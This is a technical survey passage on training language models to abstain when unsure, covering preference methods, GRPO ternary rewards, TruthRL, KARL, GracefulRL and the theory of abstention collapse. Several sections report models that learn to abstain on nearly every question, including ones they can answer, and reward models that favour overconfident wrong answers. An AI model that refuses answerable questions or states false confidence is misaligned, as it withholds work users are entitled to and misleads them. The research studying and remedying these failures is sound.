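Newer reward models have a similar bias against expressions of doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model in a public ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the phrase than with it. When the phrase came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking that answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports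 that reward models also favour replies with a high confidence score attached, and suggests that this is a cause of overconfidence in models trained on human preferences.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward model. They averaged its internal states for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference between the two averages, and removed the component along that difference before the model computed its score. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. They did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so the effect on abstention is unknown.

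### Preference methods without a reference model

In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the two kinds of pair to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They counted a question as known if at least seven of ten sampled answers were right. For unknown questions, the rejected reply was the model's most confident wrong answer.

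After supervised fine-tuning, they compared DPO with two methods that need no reference model, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). ORPO's loss is

loss = supervised loss − λ log σ(log[odds(w)/odds(l)])

where odds(y) = π(y)/(1 − π(y)) and λ weights the second term. The supervised loss is part of the method, so ORPO has a built-in safeguard against the preferred reply becoming less likely.

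The table gives results for the version with 7 billion weights. Figures are percentages of 3,000 test questions, 40% of which were unknown. The prompted tests included an instruction to abstain when unsure and two worked examples.

| Training | No prompt: right | Abstained on unknown | Prompted: right | Abstained on unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 45.5 | 12.4 |
| Supervised | 34.4 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 36.8 |
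| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 42.8 | 24.5 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 40.0 | 26.5 |

All three preference methods restored correct answers that supervised fine-tuning had lost. But without the prompt, they also removed most of the abstention. The model trained with DPO abstained on only about one in seven unknown questions. One possible reason is that about 60% of the questions were known, and their pairs all push the model towards answering.

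Song and colleagues conclude that preference methods give a better balance than supervised fine-tuning. By their own measure, the truthful rate, this is true only of CPO and ORPO, and only with the prompt. Without it, supervised fine-tuning scores 67.1% and ORPO 60.0%, and the order also reverses in the version with 13 billion weights. A developer who cannot control the prompt should test without one before adding a preference stage.

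### When the pairs go out of date

Preference pairs are built from the answers a model gives at one point in training, so they can go out of date as the model changes. Once training has made "Dallas" unlikely, the model may start to answer "Houston", and none of the stored pairs has "Houston" as the rejected answer. The labels for which questions the model knows can also go out of date. Cheng and colleagues sampled replies from the fine-tuned model, but their known and unknown labels were still based on the original one.

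A developer can rebuild the preference pairs from the current model between rounds of DPO, but Wei and colleagues found that this helped for three rounds and did harm in the fourth. *REIN* (2026) instead updates the labels during reinforcement learning. It samples several replies to each question from the current model and treats the question as known if at least one final answer is right. This updates the labels as the model changes, but the rule is as lenient as the earlier ones that need only one right answer.

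## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated preference pairs by scoring new answers from the current model throughout training. With a ternary reward, the developer also doesn't have to label questions as known or unknown first.

### How GRPO treats an abstention

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. PPO normally trains a second network to predict how well a reply will score. GRPO uses the average score of a group of replies instead:

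1. Sample several replies to the same question, often eight.
2. Score each reply.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each reply's score, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. The result is the reply's advantage.
4. Make replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight. The ternary reward gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know".

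| Group | Reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | Right-or-wrong | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Ternary | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | Right-or-wrong | 0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| | Ternary | 0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

A right-or-wrong reward discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. With the ternary reward, the first group averages −0.25, so an abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. The second group averages 0.5, so an abstention becomes less likely. In general, abstaining has a positive advantage exactly when the share of the group's attempts that are right is below the answering threshold, which is 0.5 for these scores.

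In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the exact reward for abstaining doesn't affect the advantage of abstaining, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, that advantage is 1.73 whether an abstention scores a full point more than a wrong answer or only 0.05 more. The size of the reward matters only in groups that also contain a right answer. If no reply in a group is an abstention, GRPO has no abstention to reinforce.

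### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues used this ternary reward with GRPO in TruthRL. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, and two sets of questions that require combining several facts, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The prompts always allowed "I don't know", so the results don't show how the models behave without that permission.

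Each cell below gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, averaged over the four tests. With retrieval, the model also received documents that might contain the answer.

| Method | Qwen, no retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Qwen, retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 22.7 / 61.4 | 32.1 / 53.1 | 38.6 / 46.5 | 37.7 / 54.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3 / 78.7 | 24.8 / 75.2 | 40.9 / 59.1 | 41.1 / 58.9 |
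| R-Tuning | 9.8 / 11.3 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 |
| RLKF | 16.5 / 39.1 | 24.9 / 34.7 | 31.3 / 18.7 | 37.0 / 35.4 |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 / 70.6 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 |
| TruthRL | 18.6 / 12.9 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 37.6 / 14.6 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, TruthRL scores highest in every column. Without retrieval, it is the only method that scores higher than always abstaining. Its share of right answers is 6 to 10 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, but its share of wrong answers is 29 to 58 points lower. It gives fewer right answers than the prompt in three columns and more in the fourth. With a penalty of 3, always abstaining would score higher than TruthRL in all four columns.

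TruthRL's results on some benchmarks were weaker than its averages. On Qwen without retrieval, R-Tuning scored slightly higher than TruthRL on Natural Questions (−0.9 against −1.6) and on MuSiQue (−0.7 against −1.7). R-Tuning did this by abstaining on about 76% and 96% of the questions, and both methods scored lower than a model that always abstains would. On MuSiQue, TruthRL scored below zero with both models, with and without retrieval.

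Some of the improvement comes from better answers rather than from abstaining. On CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two things, training Llama reduced wrong answers from 39.8% to 16.5% while abstention rose by only 4 percentage points, so the model mostly became better at answering. On a set of difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, however, it abstained on 84.5%, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong.

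Larger models gained less. On CRAG with retrieval, the score at a penalty of 1 rose by 32 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 for Qwen2.5 32B and 8.5 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Sampling new answers throughout training also worked better than rebuilding preference pairs between rounds. With Llama and retrieval, the best of four rounds of DPO averaged 12.6, compared with 25.6 for TruthRL.

Wei and colleagues also tried more elaborate rewards. One variant gave a full point for abstaining on questions that their 256-sample check had marked unknown. This raised the average score from 4.5 to 11.7 with the right-or-wrong reward but lowered it with the ternary reward. Three other variants combined the reward with a language model's grade of the reasoning, and none raised the score. One of these, which added the grade to the reward, improved the reasoning grade from 56.6 to 59.1 but lowered the score on CRAG from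 37.2 to 36.1. The grader had approved the reasoning behind 92% of the untrained model's right answers and only 12% of its wrong ones, so the grade added little to what the ternary reward already measured.

They also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG with retrieval. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
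|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 31 | −23 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 35 | 3 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they score the models with a penalty of 1, which has the same threshold as that reward. With a penalty of 3, which has a threshold of 0.75, the reward of 0.5 does best.

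### Training at different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty for a wrong answer, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about five to seven people, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies. About a third of the puzzles were hard. They used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

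With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones. Its accuracy on the puzzles it answered rose from 84% to 95%, and a penalty of 10 raised it above 99%.

The run with a penalty of 10 was unstable at first. The model was abstaining on about 90% of puzzles by step 80, but this had fallen to 40% by step 300, when it abstained on most of the hard puzzles and few of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, the model came to abstain on every puzzle and did not recover.

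Mohamadi and colleagues then scored every model at every penalty. The best model was usually trained with a penalty close to the scoring penalty, but the two didn't have to match exactly. At a scoring penalty of 20, the model trained at 5 averaged 0.547 points per puzzle and the model trained at 10 averaged 0.559, while the model trained without a penalty averaged −2.36.

Part of the effect may come from a limit on reply length. A reply longer than 4,096 tokens (word fragments) received 1.5 times the penalty for a wrong answer. Training soon cut the share of replies over the limit from about 40% to under 1%. The model may therefore have abstained on some puzzles that it could have solved with a longer reply.

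A penalty doesn't necessarily make the model apply the matching threshold to each question. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes similar training of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering, even on most of the problems where its success rate before training was under the threshold. At four times that penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

The model was more selective at 1.25 times the critical penalty, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training and on 1% of the rest. The success rate before training is an imperfect guide to when the model should abstain afterwards, because training also improves accuracy. In one run with a low penalty and hardly any abstention, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% in 40 steps.

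### Combining the trained models

When one model abstains, another can try the question. Mohamadi and colleagues first gave each puzzle to the model trained at a penalty of 10. If it abstained, they tried the models trained at 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, and kept the first answer. This cascade got 88.1% of puzzles right and 11.5% wrong, using an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. Taking the majority answer from up to 64 samples of the model trained without a penalty got 88% right and 12% wrong, but required much more computation.

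Asking one model again after it abstained also helped. The model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% of puzzles right on its first attempt and abstained on 19.5%. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each puzzle until the model answered, up to 64 times, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%.

Repeating the question added 15 points of right answers and about 4 points of wrong ones, so about 79% of the added answers were right. The added answers raise the score at a penalty of 1 or 3 but lower it at a penalty of 9. Repetition probably works better for puzzles than for facts, because a new attempt at reasoning can succeed where the last one failed, while a model that doesn't know someone's birthday may only guess.

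### Rewards on multiple-choice and open questions

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, with different rewards for abstaining. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical test to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

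| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

Both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining increased. Raising the reward from −0.25 to 0 increased abstention by 71 points in Granite but only 10 in Qwen. A reward that worked on one model is therefore only a rough guide to what will work on another.

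Training with a reward of 0 for abstaining lowered Qwen's share of right answers by 10 points without reducing its wrong ones, so the trained model was worse than the original. With a reward of 0.3, the model scored about the same as the original at a penalty of 1 and much better at a penalty of 3. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of less than about 10 points may be due to chance.

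On MATH, a set of competition problems without answer options, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of the problems before training, although the prompt told it to abstain unless it was certain. With eight samples per problem, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. Training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining raised right answers from 46% to 66%, but the model never abstained.

Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples that included "I don't know", so that it would sometimes abstain during reinforcement learning. In one version, they made "I don't know" the target answer for a random 30% of the examples. In another, they followed R-Tuning and made it the target for the questions that the model got wrong. They then trained both versions with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining.

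| Training on MATH | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random warm-up first | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| R-Tuning warm-up first | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

The random warm-up compares well with the original model, giving half as many wrong answers and 11 points fewer right ones. But it gave 31 points fewer right answers than reinforcement learning alone and only 8 points fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is about 4 or more.

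The poor result for R-Tuning is surprising, because its labels depend on what the model knows. Jha and colleagues suggest that the mix of labels caused it, since about 60% of the replies after the R-Tuning warm-up were "I don't know", compared with about 30% after the random one. They did not test the two kinds of label at the same ratio.

### Rewards that depend on the question

Three methods from 2026 change how strongly training favours abstention on each question. They use different estimates of what the model knows.

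Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, base the reward for abstaining on the other replies in the group. Abstaining scores 1 if no reply in the group is right, and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any is. They train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this group-based reward and the other half use a right-or-wrong reward, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain widely. In the second, all questions use the group-based reward.

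This reward favours answering more than the ordinary ternary reward does. Suppose the other seven replies in a group of eight all attempt the question, each with a probability p of being right. The chance that they are all wrong is (1 − p)⁷, so abstaining gets a higher average reward only when (1 − p)⁷ is greater than p. This happens when p is below about 0.2, whereas the threshold for the ternary reward is 0.5.

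The results fit that lower threshold. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly with KARL, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% with the fixed ternary reward. KARL scores higher at a penalty of 1 per wrong answer and lower at a penalty of 3. On Qwen2.5 7B, the fixed reward scored higher even at a penalty of 1.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the ternary reward and adjust the advantage. They add 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of attempts in the group that are right. This raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.30 to 0.63 in the first worked group, where two of six attempts are right, and lowers it from −0.71 to −1.37 in the second, where five of six are right.

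They change the advantage because changing the reward would also affect the other replies. Setting the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2s in the first group would raise the group's average and reduce the advantage of a right answer from 1.51 to 1.35. When they changed the reward instead, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

Pan and colleagues argue that the ternary reward treats all questions as equally difficult, but the worked groups show that GRPO already encourages abstention on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. Their adjustment strengthens both effects but leaves the threshold at 0.5. TIAR's gain over the fixed reward was small. It did better on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, which consists largely of unanswerable questions, with one training run for each method. If a coin toss decided each dataset, TIAR would do at least that well more than a third of the time.

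Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, worked on search agents, models that look for evidence over several steps before answering. They first measure the model's success rate p on each training question, counting anything below 5% as 5%. A right answer then scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention

1 − p^γ

where γ, which they call the courage factor, is between 0 and 1. For a question with a success rate of 25%, abstaining scores 0.75 when γ is 1 and 0.24 when γ is 0.2. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 moves the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.25. During training, they also lower the reward if the model abstains on more of a batch than its success rates predict, and raise it if the model abstains on less.

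With the adaptive reward and a γ of 0.2, Qwen2.5 7B gave 52.9% right and 27.9% wrong answers, averaged over three tests. With no reward for abstaining, it gave 55.2% right and 43.6% wrong. A fixed reward of 0.2 produced about as many wrong answers (27.3%) but fewer right ones (48.8%). This is better evidence for adapting the reward than the KARL comparison, because Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried several fixed rewards. The advantage nearly disappeared at more cautious settings. The adaptive reward with a γ of 1 led to 45.8% right and 15.9% wrong answers, and a fixed reward of 0.6 led to 43.8% right and 14.1% wrong.

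### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

When a question is unanswerable because a detail is missing, naming that detail can be more useful than only abstaining. *Abstain-R1* gives 0.3 points for abstaining on such a question and another 0.7 if a second model judges that the reply correctly identifies the problem. On answerable questions, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. Because abstaining on an answerable question scores less than answering it wrongly, this reward trains the model to recognise faulty questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge. After training, a model with 3 billion weights abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%.

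### Choosing the reward, the warm-up and the checker

A fixed reward is the better starting point, because the developer can calculate its threshold from the penalty for wrong answers in use. An adaptive reward also changes the threshold, sometimes in ways that aren't obvious, so a fair comparison needs fixed rewards at several thresholds. Gao and colleagues compared KARL with only one ternary reward, and a milder penalty for wrong answers might have given similar results. If a fixed reward loses too many right answers, the method of Zhang, Fan and colleagues has the best evidence, although only for search agents and one model. Unlike the other two methods, it needs a success rate for every training question.

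Whether to warm up with supervised fine-tuning depends on how often the model already abstains. If it abstains in 10% of its replies to the training prompts, more than half of all groups of eight replies will contain at least one abstention, and a warm-up may be unnecessary. If it abstains in 1%, only about 8% of groups will. Changing the prompt may be enough to raise the rate, and it does less damage than the warm-ups that Jha and colleagues tried.

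The warm-up can also teach skills that are hard to discover by chance. Without it, *Abstain-R1* still abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions, but correctly explained only 8.5% of them. A warm-up on worked searches kept search agents from abstaining constantly. Without one, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining made the model abstain on 99.9% of questions.

Rewarding only correctness in the first stage of training can make it impossible to teach a model to abstain later. When Gao and colleagues did this, their model stopped abstaining altogether. It never abstained in the second stage either, because its samples contained no abstentions to reward.

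The checker's errors shift the threshold at which answering scores better than abstaining. Suppose the checker rejects one right answer in five and never accepts a wrong one. A model that is always right will then appear to be right 80% of the time. At a penalty of 1, the threshold rises from a true success rate of 50% to 62.5%. At a penalty of 9, a model must appear to be right more than 90% of the time for answering to score better, so even a model that is always right does best by always abstaining. This may be why Wei and colleagues' model abstained on nearly everything when simple rules graded its answers.

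Wrongly accepted answers are a particular problem for KARL, because a single answer marked right in a group changes the reward for abstaining from 1 to −1. If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, it has a 34% chance of accepting at least one in a group of eight wrong answers. With the ordinary ternary reward, the same error rate only lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 0.5 to about 0.47.

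## Preventing collapse into constant abstention

With a ternary reward, the highest-scoring model answers the questions it is likely to get right and abstains on the rest. But training can still produce a model that abstains on nearly everything, including questions it can answer. This failure, called abstention collapse, happened in two of the runs described earlier, one with a penalty of 20 on logic puzzles and one with a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining on search tasks.

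Collapse can also happen at a penalty of 1. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions in batches of 64, abstention soon reached 100%. Learning then stopped, because every reply in a group earned the same reward. With batches of 128 and 256, the model lost accuracy early in training, but less severely.

Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which always favour abstaining and are common early in training. This explains why the collapse starts, but not why it spreads to questions the model can answer.

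### How the model stops answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. For each question, the model computes a number v and answers with probability a = σ(v), where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If an answer would be right with probability q, answering earns m = q(1 + L) − L points on average, and abstaining earns 0. The usual set-up also has an anchor, a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. Training then changes v in proportion to

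a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the starting value. Inside the brackets, m is the push from the reward and β(v − v₀) is the pull back to the starting model. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As the model stops answering, both forces fade together.

If each question had its own v, this would do little harm, because m is positive on known questions and their gates would stay open. But a network computes v for every question from the same weights. Che and colleagues represent this as

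v = c₀ + c₁φ

where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1, and all questions share c₀ and c₁.

Suppose the penalty is 4.5, which gives an answering threshold of 0.82, and the model would be right 25% of the time on four-fifths of the training questions and 95% of the time on the rest. Answering loses 3.1 points on average for a question in the first group and gains 0.7 for one in the second. The larger group therefore pushes c₀ down, which closes the gate for both. Training would have to change c₁ a lot to reopen the gate for the second group alone, but by then the updates are tiny.

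In this theory, collapse requires three conditions:

1. Abstaining is an action the model can choose during training.
2. Answering every training question would lose points on average.
3. The questions share a limited confidence signal.

The second condition is common on hard questions. Che and colleagues note that only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, appeared in 2025.

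The anchor can't prevent the collapse, because the total penalty for moving to constant abstention is small. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, the distance measured by the anchor rises by ln(1/0.12), or 2.1. At a typical β of 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 points per question, while the model in the example gains about 2 points by no longer answering. A bonus for random behaviour, another common safeguard, fades in the same way. Measuring the distance in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, would preserve a small share of answers, but Che and colleagues did not test this on a language model.

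### Why the average reward keeps rising

In the example, a model that answers every question averages −2.36 points per question. Constant abstention averages 0, and the best policy, answering only the second group, averages 0.15. A model that goes from answering everything to always abstaining therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The reward curve rises quickly and then levels off, much as it would in a successful run.

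### How group normalisation moves the threshold

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes another problem once answers are rare. In a group with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The negative advantage is the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 4.5 or 9, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. On average, training then encourages answering whenever q, the chance of being right, is above one half.

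At a penalty of 4.5, this push toward answering is wrong for questions with q between 0.5 and 0.82. Once the model answers such a question often, the size of the penalty matters again and training discourages answering. The two effects balance at roughly one answer per group, so the group size determines how often the model answers these questions.

Che and colleagues confirmed part of this by training only the gate, with the rest of Qwen2.5-1.5B fixed. Once answers were rare, the size of the penalty did not change the strength of the push. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the intended threshold but does not prevent collapse, and neither does discarding groups in which every reply has the same score.

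### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on TriviaQA and PopQA questions. They chose a mix of questions that met the second condition. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. Its first output had to be one of two tokens, one for answering and one for abstaining, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They used RLOO, a method that compares each reply's score with the average score of the other replies and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

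The table shows the median probability of answering on held-out questions from the high-accuracy group. There were 500 of these in the 1.5B runs.

| Run | Start | Step 10 | Step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, penalty (three runs) | 1.000 | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.00002 or less |
| 1.5B, control (three runs) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, penalty (one run) | 0.555 | about 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| 7B, control (one run) | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

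The 1.5B model had not forgotten the answers. When Che and colleagues forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. They also tested individual questions by sampling 256 forced answers to each at several points in training. In the three runs, 432 to 461 of the 500 questions stayed above the threshold with 95% confidence at every point.

The control used the same questions and random choices but ignored the rewards on the low-accuracy group, the questions the model mostly got wrong. The collapse disappeared, so those rewards had stopped the model from answering questions it knew. At the end of the penalty runs, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a control run at the same step, the reward gradient was 108.

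The 7B model abstained almost completely for about 6,000 steps, then partly recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions it could answer. The theory predicts such a late recovery, but few developers would continue a run for that long once it seemed finished.

Both models belong to one family, and the training mix was designed to meet the second condition. The tests also forced the models to choose between two tokens, so it is unclear how quickly a model that abstains in its own words would collapse. The full proof does not cover standard language models, in which answers and abstentions share all their weights, so the evidence for those models is experimental.

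### Why TruthRL kept answering

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues trained with a ternary reward, and their models did not collapse. Che and colleagues do not think this contradicts their own account. TruthRL's penalty was 1, which already puts the correct threshold at one half, so group normalisation did not move it. Its training questions, some of which came with retrieved documents, may also have been easy enough that answering all of them gained points overall. Che and colleagues explain the results of Pan and colleagues in the same way.

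The second explanation doesn't fit all of TruthRL's results. On CRAG without retrieval, the right-or-wrong reward made Qwen and Llama answer almost everything, and they got 35% and 43% right. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, answering everything would therefore have scored below zero. Yet with the ternary reward, the two models still answered 34% and 55% of the questions, so the second condition evidently doesn't guarantee collapse. These models may separate known from unknown questions better than the theory's single confidence signal allows.

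### Sensitivity to the reward for abstaining

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace collapse to the same fading gradient. They study any safe fallback, including abstaining, undoing changes and handing a task to another model. A success scores 1, an error scores 0 and the fallback scores c, so answering has a higher expected score than the fallback only when the probability of success is above c.

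In the simplest test, SafeMaze, a small network moves through a 15 × 15 maze. Reaching the goal within 50 steps is a success, while hitting a wall or running out of steps is an error. The fallback is a safe square at the end of a clear passage. Every maze has a solution, so a perfect player would never use the safe square.

With RLOO and c set to 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square and made many errors. At 0.2, a value close to the network's initial success rate, it reached the goal some of the time but soon stopped improving. At every value tested from 0.3 upwards, it always went to the safe square. GRPO also collapsed at 0.4, and bonuses for random behaviour did not help either method.

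### An objective whose gradient survives

Let S, F and E be the probabilities of success, fallback and error. Ordinary training maximises S + cF. The gradient of S is proportional to S itself, so when success falls from 10% to 0.1%, the push towards success becomes a hundred times weaker. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E)

The gradient of log S is the gradient of S divided by S, which cancels the shrinking factor. The push towards success is therefore about as strong when S is 0.1% as when it is 10%.

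In practice, the method estimates this gradient from sampled replies. It shares a weight of 1 − c among the successes and a weight of c among all replies that are not errors. With a c of 0.4, one right answer among 31 abstentions gets a weight of 0.61 and each abstention gets 0.01. (The actual algorithm adds a small constant to the counts to make the weights less erratic.)

Giving extra weight to successful replies has no effect when none of the sampled replies succeeds. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about 3% of groups of 32 samples contain a success. This probably explains why SafeMaze runs at c = 0.8 collapsed with 16 or 32 samples per maze but not with 64.

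The logarithms also change the best policy. If an attempt is right with probability q, the objective is highest when the model always attempts questions where q is at least c, and attempts the others with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). If c is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the model would attempt the question 40% of the time, whereas the original reward favours always abstaining. If every sampled attempt at a question fails, the question contributes only the second term, so training still favours abstaining on it.

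### Caution instructions and results

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on maths problems, using five values of c from 0 to 0.8, each with its own instruction at the end of the prompt. The instruction for 0 was to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, while the one for 0.8 was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." Changing the instruction can therefore make the same trained model more or less cautious.

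On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the careful instruction reduced the 4B model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and its right answers by only 3.1 points. Assuming the optimistic model almost never abstained, right answers fell from about 21% to 18%, and the score with a penalty of 1 point per error rose from about −58 to 9 points per hundred problems. But only about two-thirds of the careful model's answers were right, short of the 80% that a c of 0.8 requires, so always abstaining would have scored slightly higher under its training rule.

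The model sometimes abstained after its work failed a check. In one problem about marbles in an urn, it found that two whole numbers would have to multiply to 5/3, concluded that it had made a mistake, and answered "I don't know".

With c = 0.4, RLOO made the 1.7B model abstain on all its training problems. GracefulRL ended training with 21% correct answers and 58% abstentions.

Arora and colleagues also tested the 4B model on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from many subjects. Its average F1 score for abstaining on the unanswerable questions was 0.472 at c = 0.2 and 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned 4B model. This suggests the caution carries over from maths, but the margin is modest. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would score about 0.62 on the pooled set.

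In Minesweeper, the model uncovers squares on a 6 × 6 board with six mines. Hitting a mine is an error, and running out of turns without hitting one is the fallback. These are the results on 500 new boards.

| Method | c | Success | Fallback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0 | 67.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
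| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Here, caution also increased success. Arora and colleagues suggest that a safe fallback leads the model to positions that are easier to finish. Every board could also be solved without guessing, which may have let the model play more carefully without giving up successes. The model trained only on success made more errors late in the game, when a risky move was its best remaining chance of a reward.

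### Comparing the remedies

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the developer withholds answers below a threshold when the product is in use. There is no gate to close. The reward is

α × y + 1 − (y − s)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the reported confidence, and α is the weight on being right.

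The weight α has to be above 1. Without the α term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports this accurately has an average score of 0.79, while one that is right 10% of the time averages 0.91, so a model could raise its score by becoming less accurate. With an α of 2, the averages are 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher.

With α set to 2 and the same mix of questions, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so these results do not show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

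Arora and colleagues found that GracefulRL gave more correct answers at a given error rate than RLCR, an existing method that trains stated confidence. RLCR corresponds to an α of 1. In their 4B run, RLCR's accuracy peaked early and then fell while its calibration improved. A higher α might have prevented the drop in accuracy, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better.

GracefulRL suits agents that have to carry out the fallback themselves, such as one that must undo its changes to a database. By the time that agent could withhold its final answer, it would already have made the changes.

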